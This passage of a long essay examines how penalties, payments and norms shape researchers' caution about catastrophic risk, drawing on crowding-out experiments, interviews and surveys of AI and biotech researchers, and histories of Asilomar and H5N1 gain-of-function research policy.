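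Gneezy and Rustichini explain the result mainly by what parents learned. The contract did not specify what would happen to parents who were late, and some may have feared that the centre would eventually expel their child. Once there was a fine, they had reason to expect nothing worse. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, emphasise a second explanation, that the fine turned a moral duty into a service parents could buy. The service was cheap, at about the price of a babysitter for 30 to 40 minutes.

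These explanations suggest different remedies for a research group. If people break a rule more often because they know the worst penalty they face, the group should reserve a more serious one, such as loss of laboratory access, for repeated breaches. If they think they are buying permission, the group should explain whom the check protects and make clear that accepting the penalty does not make it acceptable to skip the check.

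The Haifa result may not be typical. In online surveys that described a similar day-care centre, respondents expected to be late less often if there was a fine, and showed very little sign of losing their sense of obligation. But people may not behave as they predict, and the Haifa studies recorded what parents did.

A calculation with invented numbers suggests when a penalty would backfire. Suppose a check takes 20 minutes, and a researcher does it because she would give up 25 minutes to avoid the discomfort of having skipped it. If introducing a penalty reduces those 25 minutes to 5, she will keep doing the check only if the expected penalty is more than 15 minutes. If the penalty is a half-hour delay and the group notices 90 percent of skipped checks, the expected penalty is 27 minutes, and she continues. If the group notices only 5 percent, the expected penalty is 1.5 minutes, and she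 stops. Crowding out is therefore most dangerous where breaches are hard to detect, because penalties deter least there.

The same reasoning applies to charging laboratories for risk. Such a charge is meant to put a price on danger, so researchers can treat it as a price without harm if it is set correctly. But if a cap on liability keeps the premium far too low, a laboratory may pay it and feel that it has met its obligations.

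### Payment for accepting a hazard

In a 1997 study, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss community whether they would accept a nuclear waste site there, and about 51 percent said yes. When asked to suppose they would also receive yearly compensation, only about 25 percent of the same residents agreed. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that many residents had been willing to accept the site out of civic duty, and that the offer of money had weakened this motive.

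*Does financial compensation increase the acceptance of power lines?* describes a large randomised experiment in Germany that found a similar effect. Offering residents personal payments made them less willing to accept new power lines, while offering payments to the community made no difference. The personal payments may have crowded out residents' willingness to help or alerted them to possible harms. By contrast, a randomised choice experiment by Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues found that economic incentives reduced free riding on nuclear power, in which people want the electricity but refuse to live near the waste.

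If payment does signal danger, a scientist who learns that her project carries a large risk charge has a reason to look at the risk again, even if her university pays it. A bonus for working on a dangerous project would also signal danger, but it would give her a financial reason to ignore the signal.

### How well crowding out has held up

Many psychological experiments test whether people lose interest in an enjoyable task after someone pays them to do it. *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999) combined 128 studies. Rewards for taking part, finishing or performing well reduced people's later willingness to do the task voluntarily by 0.28 to 0.40 standard deviations. Positive feedback increased it by 0.33.

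Later work casts doubt on how general the effect is. In *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?*, Esteves-Sorenson and Broce reviewed more than 100 earlier tests and ran their own. They paid people for an interesting activity in one session and unexpectedly withdrew the pay in the next. Their results on output, productivity and quitting fitted standard economic theory better than crowding out. They also found some weaker evidence that people did lower-quality work because they were disappointed at not being paid.

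Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Financial Incentives and Performance*, add that none of the psychological meta-analyses corrected for publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often than dull ones. They corrected for it in 1,568 estimates from 44 economics studies. Financial incentives had little or no average effect on performance in field experiments, and a positive but weak effect in laboratory experiments. These averages don't clearly support either the view that money greatly improves performance or the view that it harms it.

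That average is consistent with the enforcement experiments, in which small deductions worked well. Those players only had to press a different button, whereas someone offered a bonus for better work may not know how to improve it. Following a rule that requires a second person in the room is more like pressing the button, while earning a bonus for "responsible research" is more like earning the rewards that Cala and colleagues studied.

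Evidence about helping others is more relevant to duty than evidence about enjoyable tasks, because people rarely do safety work such as testing a biosafety cabinet for enjoyment. Asulin, Heller and Munichor (2024), in *Comparing the effects of non-monetary incentives and monetary incentives on prosocial behavior*, assigned 245 pairs of high school students to different incentives for collecting charitable donations. Pairs offered 1 percent of what they raised collected less than pairs who received nothing. The researchers, not the charities, funded the payments. Pairs who received public recognition and heard more about the importance of the task collected the most, ahead of those offered 10 percent. It is unclear whether the recognition or the message about importance helped, because these pairs received both.

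Other experiments on cooperation and giving also support crowding out. In 2024, other researchers replicated the crowding-out finding of Chao (2017), *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving*. *Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation*, by Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein, reports eight laboratory experiments showing that incentive contracts could reduce voluntary cooperation even after the incentives had ended. A university that tries a safety bonus for a year may therefore have less voluntary cooperation after the bonus ends than it had before.

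Payment can also make people less sensitive to how much good they are doing. In *Incentives and prosocial discomfort*, Steward, Macis and colleagues (2026) asked 31 people whether they would accept mild electric shocks in return for donations to charity, sometimes with a payment for themselves. Larger personal payments made people more willing overall, but the size of the donation then influenced their choices less. The sample was small, though each person made 210 choices. If researchers respond similarly, a bonus for caution might make them somewhat more careful everywhere but less attentive to the difference between a minor hazard and a catastrophic one.

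Together, the results suggest that small payments for acts people regard as moral can backfire, but that outside incentives do not generally destroy inner motives. IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities* reaches a similar conclusion, noting that early studies often found crowding out but incentives succeed in many cases.

Inner motivation and incentives may also suit different tasks. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (2014), a meta-analysis covering more than 200,000 people, found that inner motivation better predicted the quality of people's work, and incentives the quantity. Inner motivation mattered less when rewards depended directly on performance. Noticing an unexpected hazard is more a matter of quality, and completing a checklist more a matter of quantity, so a laboratory could enforce the checklist but rely on its staff's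 own concern to find hazards it doesn't list.

### When a rule supports a norm

Fines made parents more punctual in Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris. Deschamps and Pénin report that late pick-ups at its 32 children's centres fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013, after the town introduced a fine. Parents had helped design the scheme through a working group. The town justified the fine by the trouble lateness caused staff, not by the cost. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child in extreme cases.

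It is hard to say which of these features mattered, because they were all introduced together and there was no comparison group. Lateness was also much rarer to begin with, at about 0.6 percent of pick-ups compared with about 5 percent in Haifa. Still, the case shows that a fine can coexist with a strong norm.

Deschamps and Pénin think the norm of arriving on time is fragile because it depends on reciprocity. Parents try to be on time partly because they believe others do, and they may stop trying if they see people arriving late without consequences. A penalty can prevent this by showing that the community still takes the norm seriously.

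Researchers have more to lose than parents if others ignore a norm. If a careful group spends an extra month on a hazard review, a careless rival may publish first. A requirement that binds both groups removes that disadvantage, so researchers who already want to be careful may welcome it. The rule lowers what they lose by holding back (c) and leaves their g intact.

A new penalty can also suggest that others cannot be trusted. Deschamps and Pénin cite a 2006 study by Mulder and colleagues in which introducing sanctions could significantly reduce cooperation among players who had trusted each other strongly. A laboratory with a good safety culture might do better to present a new rule as a record of what its members already do than as a response to misconduct.

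Rules may also create values over time. A researcher who logs every possible exposure because she has to may later feel uneasy when she forgets, and teach her students to do the same. This is plausible, and it would be especially valuable for delayed harms, because the habit could outlast the official who enforced it. But a rule can also create a lasting bad habit, as the fine did in Haifa, where parents kept arriving late after it ended.

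### From parents and donors to researchers

Professional scientists may respond differently from the people in these experiments. Their years of training and their reputation among peers might make their norms harder to crowd out. But they also compete for jobs and funding, and some say that economic incentives drive their field. A payment too small to affect a scientist's budget might still offend her, and a large grant could outweigh a norm she sincerely holds.

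Evidence from charity fundraising suggests that messages alone may do little. UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* reports on a review of repeated experiments. Messages such as "most people give this amount" had much weaker effects than in the original studies, or none. People who cared more about others gave more, but reminding people of their values did not increase giving. Stories about a single named victim, a popular kind of appeal, did no better than statistics in field experiments.

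This weakens the case for some of Baum's measures more than others. An email telling virologists that most of their colleagues report near misses resembles the messages that did poorly. But the fundraising results provide little evidence about a norm that a group has built over years, in which colleagues expect reports and thank people for making them. The results also don't show whether a respected scientist would be more persuasive than a charity.

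An ethics course that mainly reminds researchers to care about the public may change little if they already do. A course that teaches them how to recognise a particular hazard and whom to tell about it gives them something new to act on. High marks in a test at the end of either course would not show that anyone behaved differently in the laboratory.

A university could test the effect of a course or a talk by a respected colleague by assigning some research groups to one of these at random and comparing them with groups that received neither. It could use automatic logs to count completed checks for a year, including several months after the last session, and have outside inspectors look for hazards that the checklist missed. Serious accidents would be too rare to use as the measure.

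## What researchers say: interviews and surveys

Most of the experiments on motives involved parents, students or charity donors. Nathan and Hyams interviewed fifteen researchers and technologists to find out how scientists themselves think about catastrophic risk. About half worked in AI and half in biotechnology. More than a third were at the top of their fields, and half of the rest were very senior.

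Nathan and Hyams began with people they or their colleagues knew, asked them to suggest others, and then looked for participants who would fill gaps in seniority, research area, location and gender. Twelve of the fifteen participants worked in the United States and the rest in the European Union. The interviews lasted 30 to 80 minutes and covered participants' views of catastrophic risks, how well those risks were governed, and who might govern them better. Nathan and Hyams labelled recurring ideas in the transcripts, revised the labels as they reread, and arrived at four themes: the engineering mindset, self-government, pure incentives, and norms and persuasion. This method can uncover attitudes that nobody would have thought to ask about in a questionnaire, but with so few participants, all hand-picked, it can't show how common those attitudes are, and Nathan and Hyams don't claim that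 it does.

### Curiosity and Collingridge misalignment

Nathan and Hyams use "the engineering mindset" to mean an overriding interest in how something works and in getting it to work. One AI researcher was happier "just focusing on understanding and building stuff". A senior AI researcher found policy "boring and distressing" and would have preferred not to think about it at all. An epidemiologist agreed that governance was important but described it as something other people have a passion for.

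A curious researcher who halts her project gives up the pleasure of finding out as well as the publications. One interviewee thought this pleasure was so strong that scientists would always find some reason to continue, whatever the danger. Nathan and Hyams add that feedback reinforces curiosity, and that scientists get feedback more easily from doing science than from working on policy.

Many interviewees described their colleagues as indifferent to governance and themselves as exceptions. They proposed many measures, such as certifying companies that make DNA to order and requiring audit trails for large data transfers, but they often worried most about a neighboring field. A researcher who had watched norms develop around DNA synthesis was "amazed" that people who design new proteins had none. A computer scientist said that developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI) know someone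 will have to build institutions to control it, but consider that somebody else's job.

Nathan and Hyams describe a pattern they call Collingridge misalignment. The scientists who work on a technology early, when it is still easy to steer, tend to ignore its governance, while those who care about its governance work in adjacent fields and have little influence over the technology. For example, a protein designer could drop a risky line of work immediately, but a DNA synthesis expert who worries about protein design can do little more than write an article about it.

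Scientists who see themselves as exceptions for caring about policy may be less unusual than they think. Nathan and Hyams suggest that scientists might care more about policy than they admit to one another, or that those who care were more willing to be interviewed. They don't choose between these explanations, but the difference matters to a laboratory considering an anonymous poll of its members. If members are hiding their concern, a poll could easily reveal it, and people might speak up once they knew that others agreed. But a poll could leave the few who care feeling more isolated if most members are indifferent.

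### Self-government, money and persuasion

Interviewees thought that scientists largely govern themselves, though not always by choice. "We can't get anyone else to govern us," said a leading biologist. Regulators need the expertise of the people doing the research, but an AI expert compared relying on those people to putting foxes in charge of a chicken coop. Several interviewees pointed to a consortium of gene-synthesis companies as a model. It is largely voluntary and covers only about 80 percent of orders, so a determined customer could try the companies that handle the rest. A scientist who helped set it up had to confront people who argued that a company would bear no responsibility if it sold smallpox to a client who then released it.

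Interviewees tended to doubt that scientists would now agree to limits like those of the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering. They rarely mentioned the public. When asked whether everyone affected by a technology might help govern it, one was in favour but struggled to see how it could work.

Interviewees mostly explained their colleagues' behavior in terms of incentives, especially money. Several noted that technical work pays best, and one described people with technical skills leaving policy work in Washington for salaries in California. A senior microbiologist said that an "altruistic" reason to follow research ethics rules was that a catastrophe would hit scientists along with everyone else. Many people would not call it altruism to avoid a disaster that would also hit them. Nathan and Hyams take his use of the word as a sign of how far the interviewees thought in terms of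 self-interest. The wish to avoid such a disaster is also a weak reason to be careful when the risk is rare, as the decision rule implies.

The interviewees were less critical of universities than of companies. The microbiologist pointed out that scientists who break the rules don't get funding. When Nathan and Hyams pressed a senior academic, who also worked in industry, on how to make AI development safer now, he hesitated and then suggested regulating big technology companies. Another researcher did criticise academics, saying that a warning about a destructive new technology makes them want to explore it. A third called the publication of the horsepox genome an eye-opener, but thought that if some journals became stricter about dangerous information, others could profit by being less careful.

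Several interviewees were uneasy about moral persuasion or hardly mentioned it. A senior biologist had improved governance by finding changes that also benefited the people being governed, and said he wasn't trying to convince anyone. When the interviewer suggested that he must once have been convinced, he laughed and said he understood other people's minds better than his own.

Others thought fashion matters. One said that being able to predict what a piece of DNA does from its sequence alone would help greatly, but that funders prefer "sexier" projects and the work can be very boring. A few said that effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can, keeps people working on governance.

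Nathan and Hyams warn that attributing everything to incentives can let scientists off too easily, because it places responsibility outside their own community. For example, a virologist may correctly complain that grant committees reward speed over care, but those committees consist largely of scientists, and she may later serve on one.

### Why frameworks for responsible research miss catastrophes

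Nathan and Hyams argue that Responsible Research and Innovation (RRI) overlooks catastrophic risk partly for psychological reasons. They think improbable but enormous dangers confuse people, so the subject seems either easy to dismiss or fit only for "a band of obsessives". The engineering mindset then gives scientists a respectable reason to ignore it, even where they discuss smaller harms.

Their other evidence is that interviewees did not bring up RRI when they talked about changing research culture. Nathan and Hyams infer that scientists see such frameworks as imposed by outsiders. That may be true, but RRI is mainly European and most interviewees worked in the United States, so many may not have come across it.

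Researchers who do come across ethics rules may not take them seriously. Nathan and Hyams cite a 2015 study in which Smith-Doerr and Vardi described "purposive decoupling" among chemists in universities and industry. The chemists distanced themselves from ethics rules and training, often by joking about them. A laboratory could therefore have all its forms in order even if nobody who signed them took the rules seriously.

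This is a problem for one of Nathan and Hyams' main proposals, that funders add catastrophic risk to the norms they already set and enforce. They also suggest teaching scientists about the Collingridge dilemma, examining academic incentives more critically, reducing the rewards for short-term thinking, encouraging scientists to take a public role, and studying why effective altruism leads some people to reflect on their work without decoupling. They tested none of these proposals. Funders' requirements reach researchers with early influence over a technology, because these researchers need grants whether or not they are interested in governance, while talks and courses are more likely to attract people who are already concerned.

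### What worries AI researchers most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that University College London (UCL) ran in June and July 2024. The UCL team emailed 99,516 authors of recent AI papers and asked, among other things, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They received 3,718 answers and sorted each by hand into up to three categories.

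| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

Only about 126 people named existential risk, but others may have had a catastrophe in mind. Some of those who worried about alignment and control, meaning whether AI will follow human values and instructions, probably did. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few of the people who named misuse described a specific case. Someone who feared an engineered pandemic and someone who feared fake product reviews could both have written "bad actors".

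A larger difficulty is that the question asks for a person's top worry, not for how likely they think a catastrophe is. A researcher who thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction, but is certain that it will help criminals commit fraud, might well name fraud. If every respondent held the same views and answered the same way, nobody would name existential risk, although all of them would put its probability at 5 percent.

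Another large survey suggests that many researchers do hold both views. In 2023, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 authors from leading AI conferences and a journal, and 2,778 replied. It asked, in several different wordings, for the probability that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. The median answer was 5 percent for most wordings and 10 percent for one.

Researchers' expectations of the technology also affect their worries. In the UCL survey, 51 percent agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24 percent disagreed. About 5 percent of those who agreed named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of those who disagreed. The low overall figure therefore partly reflects doubt that AGI will ever exist.

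Each team has criticised the other's methods. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey, Grace points out that only about 4 percent of the people UCL contacted were included in its results, compared with 15 percent for her own survey. UCL's published response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Grace's team paid participants and did not mention risk in the invitation, to make people with strong views about it less likely to dominate. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5 percent as the whole group, so committed campaigners can't account for that figure.

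O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had a special ability to predict the future, and that asking for a single probability hides their uncertainty. Grace accepts that the answers are rough guesses. People who rarely work with probabilities may give even rougher ones, and could say 5 percent when they mean something far smaller. If respondents have hardly thought about the subject, their agreement with everyone else eases concerns about bias but doesn't show that their answers are accurate.

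### A panel of specialists

People who study AI risks professionally give much higher figures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran from September to November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, including AI researchers, policy advisers and governance specialists. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

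The experts did this for two scenarios. In one, governments and companies added no new measures against AI risks. In the other, they made pragmatic and cost-effective efforts. The table gives the average probability of a catastrophe from five of the risks.

| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
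| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competitive races between developers or states | 17% | 7% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |

Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Even with pragmatic measures, none fell below 5 percent.

These percentages include disasters far less severe than extinction. Covid-19 cost an estimated $16 trillion, 160 times the study's financial threshold for a catastrophe. The percentages can't be added up to give an overall probability, because one disaster could belong to several categories.

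The experts were also likely to be more worried than most, because some had nominated themselves and each rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than experienced forecasters do. In forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths, participants put the probability by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 percent.

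The panel's answers also confirm that a person's main concerns can differ from the harms they consider most severe. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when all the experts chose their top three concerns from the full list of risks, but twentieth when specialists rated the severity of each risk. Part of the difference may be due to the two questions having different respondents.

The experts largely agreed about who is responsible. For almost every risk, they gave developers of general-purpose AI a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 out of 5, and they rated governments, regulators and standards bodies similarly. Members of the public affected by AI usually received 2 or 3 for responsibility but 4 or 5 for vulnerability, while developers were rated only moderately vulnerable, at 3 or 4. Saeri and colleagues conclude that developers face the externality that the economic models assume, and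 that their voluntary efforts would need support from regulation.

### How much priority safety research should have

Researchers have become more likely to say that AI safety deserves greater priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a survey of machine-learning researchers in which 68 percent wanted the field to give it more priority, compared with 47 percent in a similar survey in 2016. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the figure was 70 percent, and a third wanted "much more" priority, more than twice the share in 2016.

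The wording allows different ideas of safety. The definition in the 2021 paper included making AI more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what its operator intends. A researcher who only wanted fewer errors in medical software could agree that this deserved more attention without thinking about extinction.

To test the effect of wording, AI Impacts included biased AI among the examples of safety problems for only some respondents. As Trout notes, the same share of both groups wanted safety research to have more priority, but fewer people chose "much more" when the examples included bias. This is some evidence that researchers were not thinking mainly of present harms when they asked for more safety research. But they might also have thought that bias was already getting more attention than other problems, and so needed less of an increase.

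Calling for safety research to get more priority also doesn't specify what should get less. Few people object to more safety research if they don't have to give anything up. It would be better to ask researchers how much of their own field's budget they would give up for it.

### Neglect or misplaced attention?

These figures could mean that AI researchers neglect a real danger. Taken literally, a 5 percent chance of human extinction means 400 million expected deaths among people now alive. Someone who believed that would presumably worry about it more than about misinformation. Trout takes the demand for more safety research as a sign that the industry underinvests in it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. Neglect would also fit the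 experiments in which people gave too little weight to losses that were rare, delayed or shared.

However, researchers would also worry mostly about fraud and misinformation if AI posed no serious danger of extinction, and their limited knowledge of AI safety concepts is a problem only if those concepts are sound.

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the field of AI safety has misplaced its attention, favouring speculative, long-term risks over harms that are more immediate and fall unequally on different groups. They think most AI researchers regard AI as a "normal" technology, and that a few powerful voices have dominated the public debate. AI researchers and the British public chose the same top three harms from a list: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. O'Donovan and colleagues want researchers and policymakers to concentrate on harms that already concern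 people. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports similar criticism of the AI Impacts survey from people who think talk of extinction distracts from discrimination, privacy and workers' rights.

The field's publications only partly support this criticism. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted papers on AI safety and found that the share on agent foundations, the most theoretical area, fell from 17.6 percent in 2020 to 0.6 percent in 2025, while the share on robustness, defence, controlling capabilities and modelling threats rose from 18 to 60 percent. Shares for years with fewer than 50 papers are unstable, but the field has clearly moved towards large language models that people already use. Some of this work may still be aimed at future catastrophes. For example, a safeguard that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a pathogen is practical engineering meant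 to prevent a disaster that has never happened.

The two interpretations are also about different people. AI researchers in general could be neglecting catastrophic risk while the much smaller group who work on safety give it too much attention. Several of Nathan and Hyams' interviewees described the AI safety community as separate from AI researchers, which would make this more likely. More safety specialists would not solve the general neglect if the people who design new systems still left the subject to them.

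### From concern to conduct

Two thirds of the researchers in the UCL survey agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world effects. Yet nearly a quarter of the answers about their greatest worry concerned how other people use AI. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists are responsible for the research and society is responsible for its uses. The computer scientists who leave control of AGI to somebody else divide responsibility in the same way.

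Nobody in these surveys had to give anything up. In terms of the decision rule, their answers provide some information about how likely researchers think a catastrophe is (p) and hints about how much they would mind one (w), but almost none about what a researcher would lose by holding back (c) or whether she would accept that loss. Schurr and colleagues found that rare events affect people's evaluations more than their decisions, which is another reason not to infer how researchers will act from how concerned they say they are.

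The respondents were also volunteers, and more than three quarters of those in the UCL survey worked at universities or research organisations. Their views may differ from those of people who build the most capable systems at private companies.

Opinion may have changed since 2024. AI Impacts subtitled the results of its 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development. In a new survey reported by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

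Even a sincere wish for a general slowdown does not commit a researcher to stopping on her own while her rivals carry on.

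## Case histories: when biologists held back and when they did not

Biologists have had to decide several times whether to stop promising work that might contribute to a disaster. Sometimes a whole field stopped together, and once a single team went ahead. The useful questions about each decision are who lost out from the restraint, how long it lasted, who could have ignored it and what replaced it.

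### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

In the summer of 1971, Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford University, said in a course on animal viruses that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria could spread a cancer-causing gene through the population, and he urged her supervisor, Paul Berg, to stop the work. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that Berg saw no real danger at first, but Mertz told him she would not go on. After talking to colleagues and friends, Berg gave up the experiment too.

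By 1973, a new method had made it much easier to join DNA from any two organisms into what biologists call recombinant DNA. Scientists who heard about it at a conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks. The academy set up a committee under Berg, which in July 1974 called on researchers to postpone certain kinds of experiment. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) reports that everyone complied, although some scientists disagreed with the call.

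The pause ended in February 1975 with a meeting at Asilomar in California, attended by about 150 people (Michigan Public, 2025). The participants, most of them scientists, recommended that the research resume under safety precautions. Researchers were to plan containment into each experiment and match it as closely as possible to the estimated risk (*Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*). In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, issued guidelines based on these recommendations and made following the guidelines a condition of its grants. It relaxed them as evidence accumulated, and by 2015 they placed few limits on recombinant DNA work. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards but involve less red tape for low-risk research.

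The pause delayed most researchers by about seven months. Because everyone stopped at once, nobody fell behind a rival. Mertz, who had stopped alone, lost more. In 1973, John Morrow, another student in Berg's laboratory, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer on the kind of cloning experiment she had given up. Cohen and Boyer later patented the method. Mertz left for England after her doctorate, partly because she was uneasy about the social and ethical effects of genetic engineering.

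The pause did not stop people from preparing to make money from the technique. Stanford applied for its patent in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer's efforts to commercialise the method led to the founding of Genentech in 1976. Stanford argued that a patent would help it control how safely others used the technique. Yi finds little evidence that it did, and notes that a team at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new safety rules during the race to clone the insulin gene. So some researchers broke rules less demanding than the complete halt they had all kept to when there was little to gain by breaking it.

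Critics of Asilomar argue that the organisers defined the danger narrowly so that scientists would stay in control. The organisers excluded military uses and the genetic engineering of people from the agenda. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground*, the meeting concentrated on the conditions under which research should proceed and left aside whether it should. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg, who later wrote that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". Lawyers at the meeting had told them that if they did not act, less sympathetic people would. An essay republished by the Center for Genetics and Society argues that Asilomar's real legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves.

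The Asilomar organisers did want to protect their field, but a narrow agenda also made it possible to reach agreement in four days. Governments were dealing with military uses separately. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that the Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after the meeting. Scientists did not keep complete control, either. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, considered its own rules for recombinant DNA in 1976, and Ann Arbor, Michigan, had already done the same. The precautions may also have been worthwhile whatever the motive. Berg and the geneticist George Church later named better physical safety in laboratories as one of Asilomar's most important results.

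If carrying on is likely to bring strict regulation, a researcher loses less by holding back (c in the decision rule), so a pause can be in her interest even if she thinks the danger is slight.

### Bird flu

In 2011, two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which are the best animal model for human flu. Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and the other was at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. H5N1 had killed about half the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person. Fouchier called his version "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". A US advisory board first recommended that the journals leave out details of the methods, then approved revised papers, which appeared in full in 2012.

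The researchers argued that the world needed to know whether H5N1 could start a pandemic on its own. They said that if public health agencies knew which mutations to look for, they could spot a dangerous strain earlier and start work on a vaccine. *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy* (Evans, 2018) gives another of their arguments, that safer experiments can suggest that a virus might become transmissible but only gain-of-function work can demonstrate it.

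Their critics doubted that wild viruses would acquire the same mutations as laboratory ones, and feared that the papers would show others how to make a weapon. They also feared accidents, especially if less well-equipped laboratories copied the work. Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, describes a dispute over whether the experiments required the highest level of containment. Defenders answered that the teams' extra precautions, such as vaccinating staff, made the work effectively as safe, and that requiring the highest level would shut out poorer countries. Estimates of the risk of a pandemic differed enormously.

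In January 2012, the two teams and other flu researchers announced a voluntary pause. They planned to stop for 60 days but did not resume until early 2013, around the time the US government adopted criteria for funding such studies. The pause was a real concession because it delayed their next experiments by a year. But the two teams had already done the work that made them famous, and to publish it they needed to reassure the public and the advisory board. Any flu laboratory that had not joined the pause could have carried on.

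The US government imposed the next pause in 2014, after news emerged of mishaps with anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 at its own laboratories. These were failures of ordinary handling and storage, unrelated to the ferret experiments, but they made assurances about containment harder to believe. The government stopped funding experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It let some MERS studies continue because they aimed to develop an animal in which to study the disease. The pause affected researchers with American grants, while those with money from elsewhere could continue.

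The funding pause ended on 19 December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for reviewing proposals one by one. In a paper commissioned by NIH, Selgelid had recommended that reviewers judge how well each experiment did on eight considerations, such as the importance of the question and whether the risks were manageable. The framework instead required each project to satisfy all eight of its principles.

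Evans thinks one of these principles excluded almost nothing. It allowed funding only if no safer and equally effective method could answer "the same question". In biology, changing the method usually changes the question slightly, so a researcher could nearly always say that no alternative existed. For example, a gain-of-function experiment can identify the exact mutations that let one or two strains of bird flu spread between mammals, whereas safer methods give a less precise answer that covers more of the strains found in nature. Evans would have reviewers ask whether the safer study serves the same public health goal.

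He cites Gryphon Scientific's finding that gain-of-function work was uniquely useful for 9 of 24 scientific and public health goals in influenza research and 3 of 13 in coronavirus research. The finding gives some support to each side. Other methods would have helped with most of the goals, but for about a third of the influenza goals, the experiments provided something that no other method did.

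### From review to prohibition

In 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, goes further than any earlier rule by prohibiting federal funding for such work. It applies to any biological agent and lists seven outcomes, including greater transmissibility, a changed host range and the recreation of an extinct pathogen. The ban covers research that could have serious consequences for society and that either is meant to produce one of these outcomes or has a substantial risk of doing so. If a project only might produce one, an independent board must review it first. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) called this the first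 explicit prohibition, but also asked scientists to weigh the risks of every experiment, whether or not the policy covers it.

The policy creates a personal incentive that earlier rules lacked. A lead researcher must state in writing whether a proposal falls under the definitions. If her work unexpectedly falls under them later, she must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If she fails to, she and her university could lose federal funding for the life sciences for up to five years, even if no accident happens. But she loses her grant if she describes her work as dangerous, and the board may audit no more than a quarter of the statements that say a project is safe.

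The definitions also leave out some rare risks. The policy counts work as potentially dangerous only if experts think a dangerous outcome is more than trivially likely, and it excludes outcomes that are "technically possible, but highly unlikely". An experiment with a one in a thousand chance of producing a more transmissible virus might therefore need no special review.

SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation feared the wording would cause confusion. One of them, Lipsitch, told reporters that the policy could prove too lax or too strict, according to a September 2026 article on the Chinese site Huxiu. His worry is understandable because the main text presents a ban, but a footnote has instructions to weigh the benefits of medical research against the possible harm. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall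 thought the policy would discourage all research on infectious disease. Forty projects that agencies suspended in 2025 were still suspended, and about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

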